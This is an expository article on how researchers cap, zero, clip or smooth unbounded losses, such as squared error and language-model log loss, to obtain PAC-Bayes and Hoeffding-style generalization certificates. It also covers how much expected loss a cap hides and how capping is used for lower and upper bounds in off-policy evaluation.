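# Capping unbounded losses to obtain bounded-loss guarantees

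## Why do guarantees about learning need a bounded loss?

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how badly a trained model will do on new data, given how it did on data already collected. Most of these theorems assume that the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, cannot exceed a known amount. Several common losses break that assumption because a sufficiently wrong prediction can have an arbitrarily large loss. Researchers therefore impose a limit, either by capping the loss or by altering the model so that its largest possible loss is finite, and then apply the theorem. Papers often give this step only a few lines, but it determines whether the guarantee covers the rare, very large losses above the limit.

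### Loss, risk and certificate

A parcel company has a model that predicts how many hours each delivery will take. The *loss* ℓ is a non-negative number that measures how badly the model did on one example, in this case the gap in hours between the predicted and actual times. The *risk* is the expected loss on a new delivery from the same distribution as the past ones. Nobody knows that distribution, so the company can compute only the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss over a sample of n past deliveries.

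A *certificate* is a number computed from the sample that exceeds the risk with a stated probability. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the typical form: the risk is at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99. The probability is over the random draw of the sample, so a company that repeated the whole procedure on many fresh samples would get a false certificate at most 1% of the time.

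The simplest certificate applies when the company fixed its model before looking at the sample, when the deliveries are independent of one another, and when every loss lies in an interval of width Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ empirical risk + Δ · √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let D be the sum, over the n examples, of the risk minus the observed loss. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any t > 0, the expectation of exp(tD) is at most exp(nt²Δ²/8). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, then implies that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than s with probability at most exp(nt²Δ²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s/Δ² minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2ns²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the penalty in the formula,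 which is proportional to the width Δ because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality depends on Δ.

### Many candidate models

The formula fails for a model that the company picked because it did well on the same sample. Among a million models, some will look good by luck. The repair is to share out the permitted failure probability in advance. Before seeing any data, the company gives each candidate model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows the inequality for h to fail with probability P(h)·δ. The shares add up to no more than δ, so all the inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove the result in this form:

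risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + Δ · √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With a million equally weighted candidates, the penalty log(1/P(h)) is about 13.8. For neural networks, Lotfi and colleagues give more weight to models with shorter compressed descriptions, so a model that needs fewer bits has a smaller penalty. A company avoids the penalty if it holds back a test set and uses it only to check a finished model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, derive a more elaborate certificate for two frozen language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, and acknowledge that a plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter. They accept the looser bound because they want to link generalization to the models' internal features.

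A PAC-Bayes bound extends the argument to infinitely many candidates by giving a guarantee for a randomized predictor, which draws its model from a probability distribution over models. It replaces log(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from one the researcher fixed before seeing the data.

### What the width costs

For n = 10,000 deliveries and a certificate that holds with probability 95% (δ = 0.05), the penalty depends on the width as follows.

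| Width Δ (hours) | Penalty, one fixed model | Penalty, a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 29.0 |

If the empirical risk is half an hour, the certificates for a single fixed model come to 0.51, 0.62 and 12.7 hours. The last is true but close to useless. Searching through a million models multiplies the penalty by only 2.4, because the penalty grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the penalty is proportional to the width, and more data reduces it slowly. To bring the penalty at width 1,000 down to its value at width 1, the company would need a million times as many deliveries, or ten billion.

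*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper inequality that weakens this dependence without removing it. Its penalty shrinks when the observed losses vary little, but one term is still proportional to Δ, since it is the width multiplied by a complexity measure and divided by n. For one fixed model at Δ = 1,000, with the same n and δ, that term alone is at least 0.30, which is far better than 12.2.

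A better proof can't remove this problem entirely, because the sample may not contain enough information to bound the true risk. Suppose a model has zero loss except on one example in 100,000, where its loss is L. A sample of 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such example, and the empirical risk is then zero whatever the value of L. The true risk is L/100,000, which is 0.01 if L is a thousand and 10,000 if L is a billion. The sampled losses are the same in both cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two, and information about the size of L has to come from outside the sample.

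A known maximum loss is one way to obtain a guarantee, but not the only one. Alquier points out that the PAC-Bayes proofs use boundedness only to apply Hoeffding's inequality or the closely related Bernstein's inequality, so any assumption that gives similar control over the loss will work. For instance, the loss can have no maximum if its large values are as rare as those of a bell curve. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) notes that most generalization bounds hold only for bounded losses, and instead assumes that the expected value of the loss raised to some power above 1 stays below a limit. Both assumptions are weaker than a maximum, but they still concern losses that the sample may not contain.

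### Losses without a ceiling

Some losses have a finite width. The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, has width 1, and the original PAC-Bayes bounds dealt with that case. Squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and truth, has a finite width only if both numbers stay within known limits. If both lie between 0 and 100, the squared error cannot exceed 10,000, and the penalty in the example above is 122 even for one fixed model. Delivery times have no fixed upper limit, so their squared error has none either.

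*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared, absolute, Huber and cross-entropy losses as standard examples of unbounded losses. Statisticians use the Huber loss to reduce the effect of outliers, since for large errors it grows in proportion to the error rather than its square, but it still has no maximum.

Cross-entropy, or *log loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the outcome a probability of one half, 13.8 if it gave one in a million, and 230 if it gave 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), whose certificates cover a model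 with 70 billion parameters, states that the many-candidates inequality is not valid for unbounded log loss.

Any particular language model has a largest possible log loss, because its finite vocabulary and context allow only finitely many inputs. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper on non-vacuous bounds, but explain that the available limit on the loss grows exponentially with the number of layers in the network and is far too large to be useful. They also find no obvious pattern in the tail of the log loss, such as bell-curve behaviour, that could replace this limit.

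### Five devices

Three of the devices in common use apply to any loss. To compare them, take ten deliveries, one of which went to the wrong city, with losses in hours of

0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 40.

The average is 5 hours, and the misrouted parcel accounts for 4 of them.

*Capping* replaces ℓ by min(ℓ, τ), where τ is a *threshold*. At τ = 10 hours, the 40-hour loss counts as 10 hours and the average loss falls to 2 hours. The capped loss always lies between 0 and τ, so its width is τ and the theorem applies.

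*Zeroing* replaces every loss above the threshold with 0. At the same τ the average falls to 1, because the misrouted parcel still counts as one of the ten deliveries but adds no loss. Oddly, a prediction wrong by 9 hours then has a loss of 9, while one wrong by 40 hours has a loss of 0. Zeroing is still technically useful because its empirical average can be much smaller than that of the capped loss. For this reason, *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) starts from the capped loss and then switches to the zeroed loss. Papers in this field may use "truncation" for either method, so readers have to check the formula.

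*Winsorizing* replaces the most extreme values in a sample with a less extreme value from the same sample, usually an empirical quantile. Replacing the top tenth of these losses with the next largest value turns the 40 into 2.5 and makes the average 1.25. The ceiling depends on the data, so if a second parcel had arrived 30 hours off, the same rule would have turned the 40 into 30. Winsorized losses therefore have no range of fixed width, and the inequality does not apply directly to their average.

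The other two devices are specific to log loss. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives probability 0.8 to "Paris" and 10⁻⁸ to "purple". The log loss is 0.22 nats if "Paris" comes next and 18.4 nats if "purple" does.

*Probability clipping* scores any probability below a floor p_min as if it were p_min, which caps the log loss at log(1/p_min). Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, train image classifiers with a floor of 10⁻⁵. With that floor, the loss is 11.5 nats for "purple" and still 0.22 for "Paris". Their PAC-Bayes bounds require losses between 0 and 1, so they divide the clipped loss by its maximum. Readers of a results table can easily overlook that 0.1 on this scale means 1.15 nats. The floor varies between papers. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte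 Carlo* (2023) uses 10⁻⁴, which gives a maximum of 9.2 nats.

*Prediction smoothing* mixes the model's distribution with the uniform distribution, giving the uniform part weight α. Each of the V tokens then has probability at least α/V. With α = 0.1 and V = 50,000, the probability of "purple" rises to about two in a million and its loss falls to 13.1 nats, which is almost exactly the new maximum. The probability of "Paris" drops from 0.8 to 0.72, and its loss rises from 0.22 to 0.33. Smoothing thus slightly increases the loss on confident, correct predictions, which clipping leaves unchanged.

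### Changing the score or changing the predictor

Capping, zeroing, winsorizing and clipping change only the score. The parcel company still uses the same model, which is still off by 40 hours on the misrouted parcel. A certificate on the capped loss bounds the expectation of min(ℓ, 10) for that model, but it does not bound the *removed tail*, the expected amount by which losses exceed the threshold. The true risk is the sum of the two.

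Smoothing changes the predictor. In the example, the mixture's ordinary log loss, with nothing cut off, never exceeds 13.1 nats, and a certificate for the mixture covers all of that loss. That certificate does not apply to the original model. The 2024 paper on non-vacuous bounds states that its guarantee applies to the smoothed model and not the original. The main theorem of Finzi and colleagues applies to a model that is both smoothed and quantized, with its weights rounded to a few bits each.

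The same 13.1 nats can be the true log loss of the mixture or an altered score for the original model, depending on which one is in use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal describe their method as certifying the original language model without any loss of performance, but the loss in their theorem uses the smoothed probabilities. For someone who runs the unsmoothed model, their certificate bounds an altered score, and the model's own log loss can still be arbitrarily large. Clipping can likewise be treated as a change to the model or to the score. But clipped probabilities can add up to more than 1, so a developer would have to rescale them before deploying them, and the losses would then differ slightly from those in the certificate.

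## How much expected loss does a cap hide?

The removed tail, the expected loss that a cap at τ hides, depends only on how often the loss exceeds each level above τ. We can therefore calculate or bound it if we know or assume something about those frequencies.

### The area under the tail

If a loss ℓ is above τ, its excess ℓ − τ is the length of the interval from τ to ℓ. That length is also the integral, over all levels u from τ upwards, of a function that equals 1 while u is below ℓ and 0 afterwards. Taking expectations turns this function into the probability that the loss exceeds u:

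E[max(ℓ − τ, 0)] = ∫ P(ℓ > u) du, with u running from τ to infinity.

Suppose the ten parcel deliveries are the whole distribution, each with probability 1/10, and the loss is capped at 10 hours. The probability of exceeding any level between 10 and 40 hours is 1/10, because only the misrouted parcel took longer than 10 hours. Above 40 hours the probability is zero. The area under the tail probability above the cap is therefore 30 × 0.1 = 3 hours, which is the gap between the true average of 5 hours and the capped average of 2.

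Zeroing hides more than capping because it also discards the first τ hours of each loss above the threshold. The hidden amount is the removed tail plus τ·P(ℓ > τ). For the parcels, this is 3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4 hours.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues omit this extra term when they switch from the capped loss to the zeroed loss, because they equate the hidden part with the integral alone. Suppose a model's loss is always 10.1 and the threshold is 10. The zeroed empirical risk is then 0 and the integral is 0.1. The other terms in their bound can be made to vanish as the sample grows, so the bound approaches 0.1 while the true risk is 10.1. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) repeat the step in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*.

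The omission matters most when large losses are very rare. If P(ℓ > u) = e^(−u), the tail integral above τ is e^(−τ), and the missing term is τ times as large. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026), which studies algorithms that repeatedly update an estimate from noisy data, has the same gap in a lemma that covers this distribution. At a cutoff that the noise exceeds one time in a thousand, the integral is 0.001, but the full hidden amount is 0.0079. The lemma allows for a constant factor, but the ratio between these amounts grows with the cutoff and eventually exceeds any fixed constant. Adding the missing term repairs both arguments.

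### Limits from a moment bound

In practice nobody knows P(ℓ > u) for large u. A common substitute is a moment bound, the assumption that the expectation of ℓ^p is at most m_p for some p above 1. Markov's inequality then gives P(ℓ > u) ≤ m_p/u^p, and integrating from τ to infinity gives

removed tail ≤ m_p / ((p − 1)·τ^(p−1)).

This limit is valid but wasteful. Markov's inequality is exact for a distribution that puts all its large losses at one level u, and no distribution can do that for every u at once. A direct comparison of the excess with ℓ^p does better. The ratio (ℓ − τ)/ℓ^p is largest at ℓ = pτ/(p − 1), where setting its derivative to zero puts the maximum. Substituting that value gives, for every ℓ,

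max(ℓ − τ, 0) ≤ C_p · ℓ^p / τ^(p−1), where C_p = (1/p)·((p − 1)/p)^(p−1).

Taking expectations shows that the removed tail is at most C_p·m_p/τ^(p−1). At p = 2 the constant is 1/4, which gives a bound of m_2/(4τ). This constant can't be improved. When m_2 ≤ 4τ², a loss that equals 2τ with probability m_2/(4τ²) and is otherwise 0 has second moment m_2 and a removed tail of exactly m_2/(4τ).

For zeroing losses above τ, the constant is 1 for every p. Any loss above τ satisfies ℓ ≤ ℓ^p/τ^(p−1), so zeroing hides at most m_p/τ^(p−1) of the expected loss. A loss that is either 0 or slightly above τ can come arbitrarily close to this bound.

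| p | Cap, from Markov's inequality | Cap, sharp | Zeroing, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |

*Constants that multiply m_p/τ^(p−1).*

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use the Markov constant, 1/(p − 1), for the zeroed loss. The table shows that this constant is large enough up to p = 2 but too small beyond it. For the loss that is always 10.1, with p = 3, their limit on the hidden part is 5.2, but the hidden part is the full 10.1. Replacing the constant with 1 fixes the bound without changing how fast it shrinks as data accumulate.

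They also describe a way to get the sharp constant, from Pierre Alquier's doctoral thesis. Alquier replaced the loss by ℓ − C_p·ℓ^p/τ^(p−1), or by 0 where that is negative. This altered loss never exceeds τ. With p = 2 and τ = 10, it rises to 10 at a loss of 20 hours and then falls to 0 at 40 hours, so the misrouted parcel would count as 0. The inequality above shows that an ordinary cap has the same constant, and a capped loss does not fall as the original loss grows.

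The parcel example shows how much the constant matters. The second moment is about 162, so with τ = 10 the sharp limit on the removed tail is 4.0 hours, while the true value is 3 hours. The Markov limit of 16.2 hours is useless because the moment bound already limits the entire risk to √162, or 12.7 hours.

### Two heavy tails

The tail of a Pareto distribution falls as a power of the loss, with P(ℓ > u) = u^(−a) for u ≥ 1. When a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1), and by the identity, capping at τ removes τ^(1−a)/(a − 1) of it. Setting losses above τ to zero instead of capping them removes a further τ^(1−a).

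| a | True mean | Threshold | Capped mean | Zeroed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1,000 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 8.2 |

At a = 2, a cap at 10 hides 5% of the expected loss, and raising the cap tenfold cuts the hidden amount tenfold. At a = 1.1, the same cap hides more than 70%, and a cap at 1,000 still hides nearly half, even though only about one loss in 2,000 exceeds it. The cap must be 1,024 times as high to halve the hidden amount, and it must be ten billion to reduce that amount to 1 unit.

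Moment bounds help little here. A Pareto loss has a finite p-th moment only if p is below a, so at a = 1.1 the usual assumption of a finite second moment is false. Even with every finite moment known exactly and the best p chosen, the upper bound on the expected loss removed by a cap at 1,000 is about 10.8. The true value is 5.0, and the mean loss is 11.

Tails this uneven can arise in practice. Fithian and Wager (2013), in *Semiparametric exponential families for heavy-tailed data*, consider an internet company that earns 10% of its revenue from the top 0.1% of its users. If a threshold separates those users from the rest, zeroing hides the full 10%. If that threshold is 30 times the average revenue per user, a cap keeps 3 of the 10 percentage points and hides 7.

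### Which way the error goes

Capping can only lower a mean, since min(ℓ, τ) never exceeds ℓ. Statisticians often accept this downward error because capping makes an estimate more stable. Fithian and Wager simulated samples of 1,000 from a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 10.9. The plain average had a variance of 9.9, while the average capped at the best threshold had a variance of 0.50. They could find that threshold only because they knew the true mean. The capped average was typically about 0.37 too low, but its mean squared error was about one-fifteenth of the plain average's.

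More data makes a capped estimate less variable but doesn't remove the shortfall unless the cap also rises. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025) show this in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, using a formula that damps large values smoothly instead of capping them. On a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, rescaled to have mean 1, their estimate was about 0.16 too low with both 10 and 10,000 observations. A fixed cap at about 5.6 would have the same shortfall.

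Capping can only lower the mean loss. So if a number calculated from capped data is below the capped mean with probability 95%, it is below the true mean with at least that probability, whatever the shape of the tail. An upper bound on the capped mean may not be an upper bound on the true mean, which can be much larger.

A customer who wants to prove that the parcel company's predictions are wrong by more than an hour on average can cap the losses at any level and ignore the tail, because capping never raises the average. To prove that the average error is less than two hours, the company must also bound how much the losses above the cap add to the average.

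### Lower bounds on the value of a policy

In off-policy evaluation, the error from capping is in the right direction. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show. Its *value* is the expected *return*, the total reward from following it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from records collected under an old one, so people can identify a bad policy without deploying it.

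*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each recorded return by an *importance weight*, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If a sequence of actions has probability 1% under the old policy and 5% under the new one, it appears in 1% of the records with a weight of 5, so it contributes as much as it would under the new policy. The weighted returns therefore average out to the new policy's value.

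The difficulty is that these weights can range widely, because the ratios multiply from step to step. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) points out that if the old policy's probabilities are as low as about 0.1, a ten-step record can have a weight of around 10¹⁰, even though no return exceeds 1.

Thomas and his co-authors capped the weighted returns, divided them by the threshold to put them between 0 and 1, and applied a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the observed variance. They tested the method on 100,000 simulated runs of a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds on the value were as follows:

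| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, no cap | −5,831,000 |
| Bernstein's inequality with observed variance, no cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value in place of the largest possible one | 0.055 |
| Capped weighted returns | 0.154 |

The two uncapped bounds that depend on the full range are uninformative, because the value can't be negative. The best threshold was around 100, since a lower one discards too much of the mean and a higher one widens the range. A poor choice loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the threshold doesn't depend on the records used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues chose their threshold using a separate twentieth of the data.

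They also applied the method to a simulator of advertising on a large company's website, built from real visitor data. The old policy earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the new one 0.086. With two million records from the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. With five million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22.

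A gap in the records also biases the weighted average downward. If the old policy never takes some action that the new one would take, the weighted average omits the rewards from that action. Rewards are non-negative, so the average falls below the true value and the lower bound is still valid.

Some later methods cap the importance weight instead of the weighted return. With non-negative rewards, this too can only lower the mean. In a test where a policy had to name one of 26 letters, *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) found that two such rules gave more accurate estimates of a new policy's value than uncapped weights.

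### Upper bounds on harm

Now suppose the records contain harms instead of rewards, again between 0 and 1, and a company wants to show that a new policy's expected harm is below 0.01. The old policy almost never takes a certain dangerous action, so a harm of 1 appears in only one record in a million, with a weight of 50,000. The new policy's expected harm is 0.05, but capping the weighted harms at 100 reduces the average to 0.0001. If the company relied on a tight upper bound on that capped average, it would certify a policy whose expected harm is five times the permitted level.

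To fix this, Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible harm, here 1, from each harm before weighting it. Every weighted value is then zero or negative, so the extreme values are all in the lower tail. Replacing every value below −100 with −100 can only raise the mean, so an upper bound on the capped mean is also an upper bound on the original mean. Because the weights average 1, adding 1 back gives a valid upper bound on the expected harm. Chandak and colleagues use this method to bound the variance of returns, for example in a simulation of an insulin pump for diabetes patients. An upper bound on the variance requires an upper bound on the mean squared return, which capping alone would not guarantee.

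The remedy works because only the weights are extreme, while the harms have a known maximum. Log loss and delivery errors have no such maximum to subtract, so certifying that the full risk is small requires a bound on the removed tail, justified by something other than the capped data. Raising the threshold lowers that bound but widens the range of the capped loss, which loosens the guarantee, so the choice of threshold has to balance the two.

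### One limit for every candidate

When someone picks a model by looking at the sample, it isn't enough to limit the removed tail of a typical candidate, because the selected model's can be much larger. Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates always have a loss of 1. The last has zero loss except on one example in 1,000, where its loss is a million. With a cap at 10, its capped risk is 0.01, against 1 for the others, so choosing the lowest capped loss will usually select it. The removed tail averages about 1 over all the candidates, but it is almost 1,000 for this one.

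The limit therefore has to hold for every model the procedure could select, which is why Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues require one moment bound m_p to cover all candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds concern averages over models, but they need the same condition because the final distribution can concentrate on any single candidate. A company that tests one finished model on fresh data needs a limit only for that model.

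Requiring a limit for every candidate can rule out harmless cases. In their longer work, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of predicting a number with squared error when all the data lie in an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. If any real number is a possible prediction, the loss has no maximum over the candidates. But an algorithm that always predicts the sample average stays inside the interval, so its loss never exceeds 1. In such cases, a moment bound on the algorithm's actual output would be enough. They note, however, that checking this bound requires knowledge of both the data and the algorithm, and someone with that knowledge could bound the risk directly.

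## How does a bound on the capped loss become a bound on the full loss?

The risk is the capped risk plus the removed tail, so adding upper bounds on the two gives an upper bound on the risk. Pierre Alquier built a general method on this fact in his 2006 doctoral thesis. The method bounds the capped risk with a theorem for bounded losses and the removed tail with an assumption.

### Alquier's method

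Before seeing the data, the parcel company picks a positive number λ and caps the loss at τ = n/λ, so a larger λ means a lower cap. In PAC-Bayes bounds, λ also controls how strongly the data can pull the randomized predictor away from the distribution chosen in advance.

Any PAC-Bayes theorem for bounded losses applies to the capped loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use one that, in its simplest form, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

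capped risk ≤ a · (capped empirical risk) + γ·τ·K/n, where a = γ·log(γ/(γ − 1)).

Here γ is greater than 1, and both risks are averages over the randomized predictor. The complexity term K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution chosen in advance, plus log(ξ(n)/δ), where ξ(n) lies between √n and 2 + √(2n). The factor a exceeds 1. It is 1.39 at γ = 2 and falls towards 1 as γ grows, but a larger γ increases the second term.

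Next, the company needs a number T(τ) that the removed tail does not exceed for any candidate model. This number comes from an assumption about the distribution. Adding it to the bound on the capped risk gives

risk ≤ a · (capped empirical risk) + γ·τ·K/n + T(τ).

The probability δ covers only an unlucky sample. If the assumption behind T(τ) is false, the certificate can be false on almost every sample.

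Alquier originally used a different bounded-loss theorem. In his tutorial, he replaces each capped loss u by −τ·log(1 − u/τ), which makes an expectation in the proof exact. But this expression is infinite when u = τ, so if a sampled loss reaches the cap for the models in use, the theorem shows only that the capped risk is at most τ, which the cap already guarantees. The theorem above does not have this weakness.

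### The threshold when a moment bound is known

If the expectation of ℓ^p is at most m_p for every candidate, then the expected loss removed by the cap is at most a constant times m_p/τ^(p−1). Raising the cap τ shrinks this tail bound but increases the width term γ·τ·K/n. The certificate adds the sum of these two terms, called the *margin*, to the multiplied empirical risk.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues set τ = (m_p·n)^(1/p). The width term is then proportional to n^(1/p)/n = n^(−(p−1)/p), as is the tail limit, so neither dominates as the sample grows. Alquier had used λ = √n, which makes the cap √n for every p. The two choices compare as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

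| p | Margin with τ = √n | Margin with τ = (m_p·n)^(1/p) | Data needed to halve the second margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/4) | 2.5 times as much |

As p grows, the second margin approaches a rate of 1/n, and the threshold approaches the largest possible loss if there is one.

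Alquier's tutorial states that under a moment bound the tail term dominates and slows convergence. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues disagree, and the choice of λ explains why. If λ grows in proportion to n, as it must for the width term to shrink like 1/n, the cap stays at a fixed height and the tail limit never shrinks. At λ = √n, the tail limit shrinks more slowly than the width term only when p is below 2. With λ chosen to match p, the two shrink at the same rate. That rate is slower than 1/n for every finite p, so Alquier is still right that heavy tails slow convergence.

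For a fixed model whose loss varies from one delivery to the next, the empirical risk typically differs from the risk by an amount proportional to 1/√n. No valid certificate can therefore consist of the empirical risk plus a margin that shrinks faster than this. The bound's margin can shrink faster only because the bound also multiplies the empirical risk by a. If the capped empirical risk is 1 hour and γ = 2, this adds 0.39 hours however large the sample is. The company can let γ grow with n so that a approaches 1, but at p = 2 the total gap above the empirical risk then shrinks only like n^(−1/3), unless the empirical risk is itself close to zero. Rates faster than 1/√n are therefore mainly useful for models that make almost no errors on the sample.

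### Repairing the zeroed version

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state their theorems for the zeroed loss, so their bounds need a correction for the omitted τ·P(ℓ > τ). The correction doesn't change the rate. The simplest repair is to replace the zeroed empirical risk with the capped one, after which their formulas hold as printed. Keeping the zeroed loss instead requires the larger constant of 1 when p is above 2. If the threshold is then chosen again for that constant, the margin grows by a factor of (p − 1)^(1/p), which is 1.26 at p = 3 and never more than about 1.32.

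### A worked example

The threshold (m_p·n)^(1/p) gives the right rate but ignores K. Minimizing the margin with K included gives Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues a second threshold, (m_p·n/(γK))^(1/p), and a margin of

(p/(p − 1)) · m_p^(1/p) · (γK/n)^((p−1)/p).

Using the sharp constant to bound the removed tail multiplies the best threshold by (p − 1)/p and removes the factor p/(p − 1) from the margin. At p = 2, this halves both.

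Suppose the company has n = 10,000 deliveries and assumes the expected squared loss is at most m_2 = 100. Its randomized predictor has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 17. For a certificate that holds with 95% probability, log(ξ(n)/δ) is at most 8.0, so K is about 25. With γ = 2, the width term is 0.005·τ, and the limit on the hidden loss is 25/τ for capping and 100/τ for zeroing.

| Threshold (hours) | How it was chosen | Width term | Margin, capped | Margin, zeroed |
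|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | best for capping | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 100 | √n | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 141 | best for zeroing | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | (m_2·n)^(1/2) | 5.00 | 5.03 | 5.10 |

If the average loss capped at 71 hours is 1 hour, the certificate is 1.39 + 0.71, or about 2.1 hours. The moment assumption alone gives a bound of √100 = 10 hours. Zeroing can lower the empirical risk, but here the reduction would have to be about half an hour to offset the larger margin.

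The threshold with the optimal rate is the worst of the four here because it leaves all of K in the width term. The threshold √n does well only by luck, because the cap it sets depends on the unit of measurement. A company that recorded its losses in minutes would cap them at 100 minutes, or 1.7 hours. The tail limit for capping would then be 15 hours, more than the 10 hours the company already had. The thresholds that use m_p avoid this problem because they change with the unit.

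The method also requires a threshold chosen before the company sees the data, but K depends on the final predictor, which the company knows only afterwards. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide the possible values of the Kullback–Leibler divergence into intervals of length 1 and fix a threshold for each interval in advance. They allow the k-th interval a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²), and these probabilities add up to δ. The company can then use the threshold for the interval that contains its predictor's divergence. In the example, this raises K from 25 to about 32, the margin from 0.71 to 0.80, and the certificate to about 2.2 hours.

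### Squared error with Gaussian noise

Many losses have no maximum but take large values so rarely that a low cap hides almost nothing. Suppose a model predicts each delivery time correctly except for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the loss is the squared error. The probability that this loss exceeds u is at most e^(−u/(2σ²)). Integrating that from τ upwards gives

removed tail ≤ 2σ²·e^(−τ/(2σ²)).

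At τ = 2σ²·log n, the limit on the removed tail is 2σ²/n. With σ = 1 hour, the cap is 18.4 for 10,000 deliveries and 27.6 for a million. With γ and K as in the example above, the width term at n = 10,000 is 0.092, while the limit on the removed tail is 0.0002. The margin is therefore almost the same as for a loss that could not exceed 18.4, and it shrinks at the rate (log n)/n.

The second moment of this loss is 3, and a company that assumed only this bound would instead get a margin of 0.12 at n = 10,000. The ratio between the two margins grows with the sample size. At n = 1,000,000, with K unchanged, the second-moment margin is 0.012 and the other is 0.0014.

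Real models also make systematic errors. If the systematic error is at most B for every candidate, the squared error is at most 2B² plus twice the squared noise. A cap at 2B² + 4σ²·log n then removes at most 4σ²/n from the expected loss. The bound B matters because a candidate with a very large systematic error would have most of its loss above any slowly growing cap. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, credits Alquier's thesis with showing that the tail term does not dominate for squared error with bounded predictions, even when the loss has an exponential tail.

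The same reasoning works for any loss with a finite exponential moment. If the expectation of e^(sℓ) is at most M for some s > 0, the removed tail is at most (M/s)·e^(−sτ), which equals M/(sn) when the cap is τ = (log n)/s. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) uses this bound for the zeroed loss but omits the same τ·P(ℓ > τ) term. Including that term multiplies the bound at this cap by 1 + log n, or about 10 when n = 10,000. A cap that grows slowly with n is therefore still enough.

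A low cap makes the result sensitive to the assumed noise level. If the true σ is 2 hours instead of 1, a cap at 18.4 removes about 0.23 from the expected squared error, which is more than twice the margin the company had calculated.

### An upper bound without a cap

Two papers from 2026 show that a moment bound can be used without capping anything. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, derives bounds for losses with a finite moment of order between 1 and 2. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, recover Aminian's inequality for averages and extend it to more general functions of the data. For a single fixed model with a non-negative loss and 1 < p ≤ 2, the inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

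risk ≤ empirical risk + m_p^(1/p) · ( (p/(p − 1)) · log(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p).

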